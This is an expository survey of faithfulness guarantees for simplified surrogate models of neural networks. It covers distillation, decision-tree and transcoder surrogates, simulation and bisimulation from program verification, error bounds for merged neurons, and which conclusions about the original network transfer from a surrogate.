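# Faithfulness guarantees for simplified surrogate models of neural networks

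## Surrogates of neural networks and what faithfulness to the original means

A surrogate model of a neural network is a simpler model that people study in place of the network, such as a decision tree, a smaller network, or a handful of components cut out of the original. People use surrogates because the original is too large to read, too slow to analyse with formal methods, or closed to outsiders. They then use what they find in the surrogate to make claims about the original. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) describes surrogates as models of models and borrows the term "surrogative reasoning" from the philosophy of science to mean investigating one system in order to make claims about another. Such claims are only as good as the surrogate's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the original. A faithfulness guarantee is a proved or estimated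 limit on how much the surrogate and the original can differ.

### The networks

A feedforward network has an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer, each a set of nodes, or neurons. Every connection between neighbouring layers carries a number, its weight. Every node after the input layer has a bias, which is another number, and an activation function. In the notation of Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, slightly simplified, the value of a node s is

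v(s) = A( Σ W(r, s) · v(r) + b(s) ),

where r runs over the nodes of the previous layer, W is the weight, b the bias and A the activation function. A common choice for A is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases. After that the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

As a running example, let the original network be f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for inputs x between −1 and 1. It has one input, two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, no biases, and an output that adds the two neurons. The first neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged and the second flips the sign of negative ones, so the output is the absolute value, |x|. Olah (2025) uses a many-input version of this network in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

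Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, which turn each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. The residual stream is the running sum of vectors that each block reads from and adds to. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small feedforward network, transforms each token's vector separately. This picture is simplified, but Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that it fits most model families whose design is public.

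### Kinds of surrogate

Many surrogates need nothing from the original except its answers. Someone feeds inputs to f, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model g to them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) writes the problem as a search through a class G of readable models:

minimise L(g, f) + λR(g) over all g in G.

L measures how much the surrogate and the original disagree, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets how much disagreement to accept for a simpler surrogate.

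The readable surrogate is often a decision tree. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a single tree to approximate all of it. A global linear model also approximates the whole network, using a weighted sum of the input features. Both are crude for a network with a complicated decision boundary, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that builds a local linear model meant only for the neighbourhood of one input. LIME makes variants of that input by blanking out random words or patches of the image, collects the classifier's answer to each variant, and fits a short linear model that gives the nearest variants the most weight.

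A distilled student is a smaller neural network. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trains the student on the probabilities that a large network gives to every class. These hold more information than the correct label alone. For example, the large network may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck and a far smaller one of showing a carrot. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes methods that also train the student to match the large network's hidden layers. This is a stricter requirement than matching its outputs.

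Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time, updating an internal state after each. Their natural surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build one by having the network classify sequences, proposing an automaton that fits the answers, and then searching for a sequence on which the two differ. They use each difference to improve the automaton and stop when the search finds no more. They note that this does not prove the automaton equivalent to the network.

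Other methods build the surrogate from the network's weights. Prabhakar shrinks a network by merging neurons in the same layer that have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer. This grouping is a bisimulation, a relation under which each of two systems can match every step of the other, and the smaller network computes exactly the same function as the original. If the biases and total incoming weights are only approximately equal, the two networks' outputs may differ, but Prabhakar bounds the difference.

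Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the internal algorithms of networks, mostly replace parts of the original network. A circuit is a subgraph of the original that is said to produce a given behaviour, with everything outside it fixed or replaced. Circuits made of single neurons are hard to read because one neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a replacement network, a wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes the two main varieties by their training targets. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, the activations at some point in the model. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so it replaces a piece of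 computation rather than only redescribing activations. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoders that span several layers, then traces individual steps through the resulting model.

The most abstract surrogate is a high-level program. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets and found that the solutions resembled a handwritten algorithm in which the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. Comparing such a program with a network requires an abstraction map, which maps the network's internal states to states of the program.

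### What a faithfulness claim has to specify

To be checkable, a claim that a tree is faithful to a network must state which property is supposed to carry over from the surrogate to the original, on which set of inputs (the domain), with how much error, and whether the claim covers every input in the domain or only most of them.

The running example shows how much these choices matter. Let the surrogate be g(x) = x, which agrees with f perfectly on non-negative inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs are negative, spread uniformly between −1 and 0. On a negative input f gives −x and g gives x, so the error is 2|x|, which averages 1 over the negative inputs and 0.01 over all inputs. The average over all inputs makes g look excellent. At x = −1, however, f gives 1 and g gives −1, an error of 2, when the outputs of f only range from 0 to 1. Anyone who reads g will also wrongly conclude that the output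 of f always rises with x, when it falls as x goes from −1 to 0.

The worst-case error, δ, is the largest distance between the outputs of the surrogate and the original anywhere on the domain, here 2. The average-case error, ε, is the probability that they disagree on a randomly drawn input, here 0.01. One can be small when the other is large. A surrogate that returned |x| + 0.001 would disagree with f on every input, so ε would be 1, but δ would be only 0.001. Estimating ε from a random sample requires a third number, η, the probability that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the guarantee wrong.

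Ladner and Althoff use a strict definition of faithfulness. They call a transcoder faithful when every coordinate of its output stays within a small δ of the MLP layer's output, for all points in a set built to contain rewordings of a sentence. They note that most evaluations report only the reconstruction error on clean text.

The choice of domain can reverse a conclusion. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) used a small network trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. They fitted logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers, to the network's answers inside circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The network and the input stayed the same, so whether it was right to say "this feature counts in favour" depended on the radius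 the analyst chose. This is a toy example in two dimensions, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that a LIME surrogate that is faithful near one input need not be faithful elsewhere.

A surrogate sometimes agrees with the original network on kinds of input that were not used to fit it. Hinton and colleagues trained a student network to recognise handwritten digits after removing every 3 from its training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised its output bias for that class. However, they tuned that correction on the test set, and nobody could have predicted the result from the student's accuracy on the other nine digits.

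Faithfulness also depends on which property is compared. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asked when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, using the log-odds they gave yes against no and how much deleting each sentence of the prompt changed those log-odds. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers' log-odds and 0.45 for the effects of deletion. So two models can agree fairly well on the answers but much less on which sentences those answers depend on. The models were trained separately rather than fitted to an original as surrogates, which probably widens the gap, but a score for one property is still poor evidence for another.

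In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against expecting faithfulness with no error and no exceptions. An interpretation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it must deviate on some inputs. They prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or regions of the input space. This advice is sensible, but simplifying a network does not always change its outputs. Prabhakar's exact merging, for example, removes redundant neurons and leaves the outputs the same. Prabhakar also concedes that many networks have few neurons that can merge exactly, so in practice the question is usually still how large δ or ε is.

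### Same outputs, same steps, right answers

A surrogate is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same or nearly the same outputs as the original over a stated domain. It is mechanistically faithful if it also reaches those outputs by the same intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this distinction under slightly different names in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their account, an explanation is faithful in the stronger sense to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer closely match the model's over some distribution of data, so this kind of faithfulness also depends on a domain.

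A surrogate can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Another small network, h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, equals |x| exactly between −1 and 1, so its δ against f is zero. At x = 0.5, the second hidden neuron of f is inactive, and switching it off changes nothing. Switching off the second hidden neuron of h lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. The outputs also differ outside the domain; at x = 2, f gives 2 and h gives 3. So h is as good as f for finding f's outputs between −1 and 1, but it is not a reliable guide for editing f or predicting its outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

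Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list this assumption without endorsing it, and f and h are a counterexample on [−1, 1]. Olah thinks that replacing a model layer by layer leaves less room for matching predictions with different reasoning, since each transcoder has to reproduce the true state after a single step. Transcoders that span layers have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a toy model whose circuits the researchers knew beforehand, these transcoders turned long chains of steps into sums of short ones while the behaviour still matched.

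A surrogate's accuracy on the task is separate from its faithfulness to the network. If the task had been to output x itself, g would have been perfect and f wrong on every negative input, but g would be no more faithful to f. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a real case in data on medical insurance costs, using R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. A neural network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and an ordinary linear regression reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network matched its outputs with an R² of 0.92, yet scored only 0.67 on the true costs, below the ordinary regression. This is one small network on one dataset, but the surrogate left 8% of the variation in the network's output unexplained, and that 8% can include whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

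A test of faithfulness should therefore not use correct labels, because a faithful surrogate has to reproduce the original's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg give the same advice, and they also rule out human judgements of how convincing an explanation looks, since people who could tell whether it matched the model would not need the explanation.

The strictest evidence for faithfulness comes from proofs by simulation and bisimulation, error bounds for merged neurons, and verifiers that bound δ for two given networks or for a circuit or replacement network inside a larger model. Random sampling gives weaker guarantees on ε, with a stated η. Fidelity scores measure agreement on a finite set of held-out inputs, and interventions test the mechanism by changing values inside the network. Controlled experiments use networks or tasks that researchers understand well enough to detect when a surrogate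 scores well but is misleading.

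## Simulation and bisimulation, and which conclusions they carry over

The theory behind the strictest of these proofs comes from program verification. In 1970 Robin Milner, then at Swansea, noticed that programmers often store data in a fast but awkward form while thinking about it in a natural one. His example was a program that replaces a character in a text. It worked on arrays but would be much easier to understand if it worked on strings. In a handwritten memo, partly transcribed in *where simulation came from* (2025), he called the easier version "the ideal program that never got written". In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), he called the link between two such programs a simulation. Given a simulation, a proof that the ideal program is correct also covers the real one. Engineers still verify large systems this way, including the seL4 operating-system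 kernel.

### Matching one system's steps with another's

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set of labels and, for each label, a list of which states lead to which. Pous and Sangiorgi (2019), in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements*, describe it as essentially a directed graph with labels on its arrows. Take a drinks machine that gives tea and coffee in turn. It starts in state A and has four states:

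A –coin→ T –tea→ B –coin→ C –coffee→ A

A surrogate for this machine leaves out whose turn it is. It has two states, idle and ready. A coin takes it from idle to ready, and either drink takes it back to idle.

A simulation relation is a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of the original and t is a state of the surrogate. For every pair in the set, if the original can move from s to s′ under some label, the surrogate must be able to move from t to some t′ under the same label, with (s′, t′) also in the set. If the set contains the pair of starting states, the surrogate simulates the original.

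In the example, the pairs are (A, idle), (B, idle), (T, ready) and (C, ready). Each of the original's four transitions has a match in the surrogate. For instance, when a coin takes the original from B to C, a coin takes the surrogate from idle to ready, and (C, ready) is one of the pairs. Checking these four transitions is enough to cover runs of any length. Sangiorgi thinks this proof technique may be the most important contribution of Milner's early papers, in a passage reproduced in *where simulation came from*.

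The verb "simulates" can be confusing because it is used in opposite directions. In Milner's memo, the real program simulates the ideal one, but most later authors say that the simpler system simulates the more detailed one.

### What simulation carries over

If the surrogate simulates the original, every run of the original has a matching run in the surrogate. This follows by induction, because the starting states are paired and each step of the original from a paired state has a matching step in the surrogate that leads to another pair. So if no run of the surrogate does something bad, no run of the original does either. For example, the two-state machine never gives two drinks for one coin, so neither does the four-state machine. Such an inference requires paired states to agree on every fact used to state the property.

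The inference does not work in reverse. The surrogate has the run coin, tea, coin, tea, which the original cannot produce. Such a run is called spurious. Someone who studied only the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the machine can give two teas in a row.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, made this into a practical method for checking circuits and programs. They choose an abstraction map for each variable, for example one that keeps only a number's remainder after division by some integer. Each abstract state then gets every transition that any of its underlying states has. They prove that the map turns each path of the original system into a path of the abstract one, and that any property of the form "on all paths, ..." that holds in the abstract system also holds in the original. Such properties include "every request eventually leads to a grant"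 as well as the absence of bad events. They used the method to verify a processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

Even the abstract system was often impractical to compute, because computing it required a representation of the original. So they derived an approximation with some extra transitions directly from the program's text. These transitions can add spurious runs but cannot remove real ones, so the guarantee still holds.

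Statements about what is possible do not carry over from a surrogate that only simulates the original. The two-state machine offers coffee after every coin, but in the original the first coin buys only tea. The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) give a typical example, the requirement that from every state on every run, some continuation leads to a reset. The surrogate may have a route to the reset that the original lacks. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in control engineering, where a controller for the real system may exist even if engineers cannot find one for an abstraction that only simulates it.

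For neural networks, the harder condition to meet is that the surrogate simulates the original at all. A decision tree or distilled student fitted to a network's answers normally does not. It gives a single output for each input, and wherever that output differs from the network's, the surrogate lacks a behaviour that the network has. Finding no bad outputs in the surrogate therefore does not prove that the network has none. To simulate the network, a surrogate has to return a set of possible outputs that always contains the network's own. Prabhakar mentions several reduction methods of this kind, including interval neural networks.

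### Refining a surrogate that is too coarse

When the surrogate has a bad run, the analyst needs to know whether the original has it too. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, which Clarke, Grumberg and three colleagues published in 2000, builds on the earlier method and automates the answer:

1. Check the property on the surrogate. If it holds there, it holds for the original, and the work is done.
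2. If it fails, take the bad run and try to replay it on the original. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real.
3. If the replay gets stuck, the run was spurious. Find the merged state that made it possible, split that state and start again.

Suppose the property is that the drinks machine never gives two teas in a row. The surrogate violates it with the run coin, tea, coin, tea. Replaying this run on the original goes from A through T and B to C, then gets stuck because C gives only coffee. The surrogate's ready state had merged C with T, so the analyst splits it. The new surrogate has three states, and a coin can lead from idle to either T or C. It still allows two teas in a row, by going to T twice. The replay now fails one step earlier, because B leads only to C. The analyst then splits idle into A and B, which gives back the original.

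Checking this property required every distinction that the original makes, so the surrogate was no smaller than the original. A real machine would also have a different state for every number of coins in its box, but refinement would leave those states merged because the spurious runs do not depend on the number of coins. On a finite system the refinement loop always ends, because every round splits at least one merged state, but in the worst case it ends with the original system. The published experiments include a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code.

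The same idea works for a network if the surrogate returns ranges. In the running example, f(x) = |x| for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the surrogate gives the range 0 to 1 for every input. The analyst wants to show that the output stays below 0.6 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, but the surrogate allows a spurious output of 1 there. Splitting the domain at −0.5 and 0.5 and computing a new range for the middle part gives 0 to 0.5, which proves the claim. The automata that Weiss and colleagues extract from recurrent networks cannot be used for such proofs, because they can miss real behaviour as well as add spurious behaviour.

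### Matching in both directions

*Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* (Park, 1981) introduced the stronger relation, bisimulation, which requires a single set of state pairs to work in both directions. For each pair (s, t) in the set, the surrogate can match every step the original takes from s, the original can match every step the surrogate takes from t, and the resulting states again form a pair in the set. The drinks machine and its two-state surrogate fail this test because the surrogate can give coffee from ready, but the original cannot give coffee from T.

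Pous and Sangiorgi retell an example of Milner's in which the test succeeds. Two locks are each either free or in use, so together they have four states. The surrogate only counts the locks in use, so it has three states, 0, 1 and 2. Each state of the locks is paired with its count. When exactly one lock is in use, whichever it is, a user can take the other lock or put that one back, and the counter at 1 allows the same two steps. The other pairs match too. An analyst can therefore ignore which lock is in use without losing anything that can be expressed with the labels "take" and "put back".

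Bisimulation is stronger than two simulations, one in each direction, as the slides *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic* show. Suppose that a coin sometimes makes a drinks machine ready to give a drink and sometimes jams it permanently, while the surrogate always becomes ready. The surrogate simulates the machine, because the jammed state has no steps and can therefore be paired with the surrogate's ready state. The machine simulates the surrogate, because it can do everything the surrogate does. But no single relation works in both directions, because the jammed state cannot match the ready state's step of giving a drink. So although each simulates the other, "after every coin it is possible to get a drink" is true of the surrogate and false of the machine.

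Matthew Hennessy and Milner used a small logic to work out which properties bisimulation preserves. Its formulas combine "and" and "not" with statements of the form ⟨a⟩φ, which means that some step labelled a leads to a state where φ holds. Two bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same formulas. The proof is by induction on formula length. If ⟨a⟩φ holds at s, some a-step leads from s to a state s′ where φ holds. The bisimilar state t has a matching step to some t′ that is bisimilar to s′, and since φ is shorter than ⟨a⟩φ, the induction hypothesis implies that φ also holds at t′. The proof for negation relies on matching steps in both directions, so it fails for a simulation, which matches them in only one.

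Conversely, if every state has finitely many successors under each label, states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas but t cannot match some a-step from s to s′. Then for each a-successor of t, some formula is true at s′ and false at that successor. The conjunction φ of these finitely many formulas is true at s′ and false at every a-successor of t, so ⟨a⟩φ is true at s and false at t, which contradicts the assumption. So in such systems, if the surrogate and the original are not bisimilar, some formula is true of one and false of the other. Bisimulation also preserves the formulas of richer branching-time logics, which combine claims about all runs with claims about some run and can express the reset requirement.

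Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls the two levels of guarantee weak and strong preservation. Under weak preservation, statements that are true of the surrogate are also true of the original. Strong preservation adds that statements that are false of the surrogate are false of the original, but it usually requires a much larger surrogate. Clarke and colleagues give conditions under which their abstractions become exact, but report that in their experience exact abstractions allow very little simplification. An analyst who only needs statements about all runs doesn't need bisimulation. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, show that simulation in both directions preserves these statements exactly and yields smaller models than bisimulation.

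### What bisimulation means for a function

A trained feedforward network is deterministic, so each input leads through one sequence of hidden values to one output. Park proved that two deterministic automata are bisimilar exactly when they accept the same sequences. Something similar holds for functions if each layer counts as one step and only inputs and outputs are visible. The earlier two-neuron networks f and h both output |x| for x between −1 and 1. Pairing the hidden values of f at each x with those of h at the same x gives every step a match in both directions, so the two networks are bisimilar on that domain even though they compute |x| in different ways.

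A bisimulation is evidence of mechanistic faithfulness only if the observations it compares include the hidden values, or the relevant facts about them. It also covers only the states in the relation. Switching off a hidden neuron can create a combination of values that no input produces. Causal abstraction, the theory behind many intervention tests, adds requirements for states created this way.

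### Bounded error at every step

Exact matching is rare in systems with continuous values, so Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed approximate bisimulation, which allows the outputs of paired states to differ by at most some distance δ. As before, each system must be able to match every step of the other so that the resulting states again form a pair. By the earlier induction, the outputs along matched runs stay within δ of each other, however long the runs are.

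The hard part is finding a relation that every step preserves. Suppose a room's temperature is x degrees from its target and this gap halves every minute. The surrogate also halves the gap but then rounds it to the nearest tenth of a degree, which adds an error of at most 0.05. The relation pairs any two values that differ by at most 0.1. Halving shrinks their difference to at most 0.05 and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the new values are also a pair. A surrogate that starts within 0.1 degrees of the true gap therefore stays within 0.1 degrees of it. If the gap doubled every minute instead, a difference of 0.1 would become 0.2 before any rounding, and no fixed bound would hold.

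Saharsh and colleagues rely on a stability condition under which runs that start apart draw closer together. Because their systems are noisy, they bound the average distance, or the average of a power of that distance, rather than the worst case. They also assemble the relation from relations for the parts. In tests on the heating of a ring of rooms, building the surrogate for the whole ring at once stopped working beyond ten rooms, while their method worked up to fourteen. Prabhakar's approximate merging of neurons applies the same idea to the layers of a network, with a bound that depends on the weights.

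Markov decision processes need a different measure of error. In such a process an agent in state s chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state with probabilities P(s, a). Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. This is fragile, since a change of one part in a million to a single probability can destroy it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states. In one common form it satisfies

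d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

Here W is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that one can get by pairing off the possible next states of s with those of t. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. It also limits how much their values can differ, where the value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy expects from s:

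|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof is by induction on the steps of value iteration, which computes V* by starting with zero for every state and repeatedly looking one step further ahead. The bound holds at the start because all values are equal. If it holds for n steps of lookahead, then after any action the expected n-step values differ by at most W. Multiplying by γ and adding the difference in reward gives at most d(s, t), so the bound also holds for n + 1 steps.

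For example, suppose two states give rewards that differ by 0.1, and γ = 0.9. If every action leads from both states to the same third state, their distance is 0.1. If each state always leads back to itself, the distance satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1. The states' values also differ by 1 in that case, so the bound can be tight. To compare an original process with a surrogate, one treats them as two disconnected parts of one larger process and computes the distance between matching states. This requires the rewards and transition probabilities, but people who distil a policy from a trained agent often have only samples.

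### World models that an agent cannot tell apart

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply bisimulation to an AI agent's environment rather than to the agent. Developers may want to test an agent in a simulated world before releasing it, but a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation. The agent has access only to its actions and the outcomes that follow. Rosas and colleagues call the probabilities of outcomes given actions the interface. Any two world models with the same interface are interchangeable for every possible agent.

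A world model can be modeled as a transducer, a machine that takes an action, then produces an outcome and updates a hidden state with certain probabilities. A reduction merges hidden states while preserving the probability of each outcome and the probability of moving to each merged state after a given action and outcome. A merging is a reduction exactly when it comes from a bisimulation, and every reduction leaves the interface unchanged. A test in the smaller world therefore gives the same distribution of results as a test in the larger one, whatever the agent's design. The guarantee does not cover errors that the larger model already had about the real world.

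Merging bisimilar states does not always produce the smallest possible model. Suppose one hidden state behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others. It is redundant, because the model could go to one of those two at random instead. Bisimulation keeps it because no other single state behaves the same way. Accepting approximate matches does not solve this, because it distorts the interface. Rosas and colleagues show that one can always remove such redundancy by allowing negative "probabilities" for the hidden states. The outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, but nobody can sample a history of hidden states from such a model or interpret it as an account of what happened. They describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

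For interpretability, they turn to predictive models, whose hidden state contains only information from past actions and outcomes. One such model, the ε-transducer, treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. The ε in its name is unrelated to the error rate ε. They prove that merging all bisimilar states in any predictive model of the interface produces the ε-transducer, up to a renaming of states. Bisimulation therefore finds the smallest predictive model, although it does not find the smallest world model in general.

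From this, a researcher can tell which distinctions an ideal predictor must keep and which it can drop before looking inside a network. Rosas and colleagues connect it with earlier work that found a geometry of such predictive beliefs in the residual stream of transformers. However, the theorem is about ideal prediction. A trained network may predict less well or keep distinctions it does not need, so researchers have to measure that network to find out whether its hidden values follow the ε-transducer.

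### From a bound on outputs to a conclusion

For most surrogates of neural networks, the best available guarantee is a bound δ on the worst-case error over the domain, and some conclusions follow directly from this bound.

Thresholds carry over from the surrogate g to the original f with a margin of δ. If g(x) ≤ c − δ for every x in the domain, then f(x) ≤ g(x) + δ ≤ c. For example, if a risk score must never exceed 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the analyst only has to show that the surrogate's score never exceeds 0.75. If the surrogate's score is above 0.85 for some input, the original's score is too high for that input. If the surrogate's highest score is between 0.75 and 0.85, the result is inconclusive, and the analyst has to check f directly or find a surrogate with a smaller δ.

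The chosen class transfers when the surrogate's lead is greater than 2δ. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If g gives class i a score more than 2δ above that of every other class j, then

f_i(x) ≥ g_i(x) − δ > g_j(x) + δ ≥ f_j(x),

so f picks class i as well. The factor of 2 is there because the error can lower the winner and raise the runner-up at the same time. With δ = 0.1, scores of 0.55 and 0.40 in the surrogate are compatible with 0.45 and 0.50 in the original, which reverses the decision. Scores of 0.65 and 0.40 are safe. If the lead stays above 2δ throughout a neighbourhood of some input, the original's decision is constant on that neighbourhood, so a proof of robustness for the surrogate becomes one for the original.

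The maximum values of f and g on the domain differ by at most δ, as do their averages over any given distribution of inputs. The input that maximizes g may be far from the one that maximizes f, but f's value at g's maximizer is at most 2δ below f's maximum.

Sensitivities do not transfer. Let

g(x) = f(x) + δ sin(x/δ²).

Let g(x) = f(x) + δ sin(x/δ²), with δ > 0. The sine lies between −1 and 1, so g stays within δ of f. But the slope of the added term is cos(x/δ²)/δ, which can be as large as 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.01, while the slopes can differ by 100. Reducing δ brings the outputs closer together but increases the largest difference between the slopes. An explanation based on g's slopes, such as a ranking of input features by how much a tiny change in each affects the output, can therefore be completely wrong for f even when δ is very small.

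Common surrogates can match a function's values closely and still get its slope wrong. A decision tree with 100 leaves can approximate |x| between −1 and 1 with steps of width 0.02 and stay within 0.01 of it everywhere. The tree's slope is zero except at the jumps, whereas the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

Conclusions about changes over a larger distance are safer. If x moves by s, the changes in f and g differ by at most 2δ, so their average slopes over that distance differ by at most 2δ/s. With δ = 0.01 and s = 0.5, that bound is 0.04. The tree's average slope between 0.2 and 0.7 is therefore a good guide to the network's, although its slope at 0.2 is not.

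Comparing the slopes of f and g at a point requires a second bound, on how quickly the slope of f − g can change. If the second derivative of f − g never exceeds B in size, and the domain extends at least 2√(δ/B) to one side of the point, then the slopes of f and g differ there by at most 2√(δB). With B = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is 0.02. In the sine example B is 1/δ³, so the limit is 2/δ, which is too large to be useful. ReLU networks have no such B in general, because their slopes jump where a neuron switches on or off, so a guarantee about their sensitivities has to bound the difference in slopes directly.

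## Merging neurons with a proven error bound

Merging neurons of the original network is one way to build a surrogate with a bound on the worst-case error δ. The network's weights then limit how much the two outputs can differ, so the bound can cover untested inputs.

### Neurons that always have the same value

Prabhakar's bisimulation groups two neurons in a layer if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer, even if their individual weights differ. In the paper's example, neurons A and B form a group in one layer, and C and D form a group in the next. C receives weights 1 and 3 from A and B, and D receives weights 2 and 2, so both totals are 4.

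Merging replaces each group with one neuron and uses the total as its incoming weight, so a single connection of weight 4 replaces the four connections between the two pairs. If A and B both have the value v, C receives 1·v + 3·v = 4v, D receives 2·v + 2·v = 4v, and the neuron that replaces C and D also receives 4v.

The general proof is by induction over the layers. The claim is that, for any input, all the neurons in a group have the same value and the merged neuron has that value too. In the input layer each input is its own group, so there is nothing to prove. Now suppose the claim holds for one layer, and let v_S be the common value of group S in that layer. A neuron s in the next layer computes

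A( Σ v_S · (total weight from S to s) + b(s) ),

where the sum runs over the groups S. The activation function, the bias and the totals are the same for every neuron in the group of s, and the merged neuron has the same ones. So the claim holds for this layer as well, and eventually for the output.

The surrogate's outputs equal the original network's, and each merged neuron has exactly the value of every neuron it replaces, so the surrogate is mechanistically faithful on every input. As with any bisimulation, the guarantee does not cover states that no input produces, such as C switched off while D stays on.

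### Finding the groups

Prabhakar's algorithm starts with groups that are as large as possible and splits them only when it has to:

1. Put all the neurons of a layer in one group, then split it by activation function and bias.
2. Look for a group whose members receive different total weights from some group in the previous layer.
3. Split it so that members with equal totals stay together, and go back to step 2 until no such group is left.

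The algorithm always ends, because every split adds a group and the number of neurons is finite. It also produces the coarsest grouping that meets the conditions. Suppose some valid grouping puts C and D together. At every stage, the algorithm's groups are unions of groups from that valid grouping. C and D receive equal totals from each group in the valid grouping, so they also receive equal totals from the unions, and no split separates them.

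The running time is O(n̂(m + n log n)), where n is the number of neurons, m the number of connections and n̂ the number of neurons after merging, because there are at most n̂ splits and each takes a pass over the connections and a sort. As printed, the algorithm starts with all the inputs in a single group and never splits it. The equivalence would then hold only when all the inputs have the same value, so each input has to start in its own group.

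The merged network is the smallest that this kind of grouping can produce, but a smaller network may compute the same function. For example, ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x), so one neuron could replace both, but the grouping keeps them separate because their incoming weights differ.

### A tolerance on the weights

The approximate version lets biases and total incoming weights differ by up to a tolerance τ. The merged network is then no longer unique. If two neurons have incoming weights 0.8 and 1.0 and τ is 0.2, the merged neuron can take either weight. There may also be no coarsest grouping, because a third neuron can be within τ of the second but not of the first. The second can merge with either of the others, but the three cannot all merge together.

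Let e be the most by which a merged neuron's value can differ from that of any neuron it replaces. Prabhakar proves that one more layer turns an error of e into at most a·e + b, where

a = L · c · w and b = L · (p · M + 1) · τ.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For ReLU, L is 1. The widest layer has c neurons, the largest weight has size w, no layer has more than p groups, and the neurons' values have size at most M. The term a·e is the error from the previous layer. The term b is new error, which arises because each of up to p totals can be off by τ and multiplies a value of up to M, and the bias can also be off by τ.

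The proof doubles e before passing it on, because two neurons that are each within e of the merged neuron can be 2e apart. Starting from no error at the input, this gives

e_i = 2a · e_{i−1} + b,

and after k layers

e_k = ((2a)^k − 1) · b / (2a − 1).

The printed theorem has (2/a)^k instead of (2a)^k. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) also treats this as a typo.

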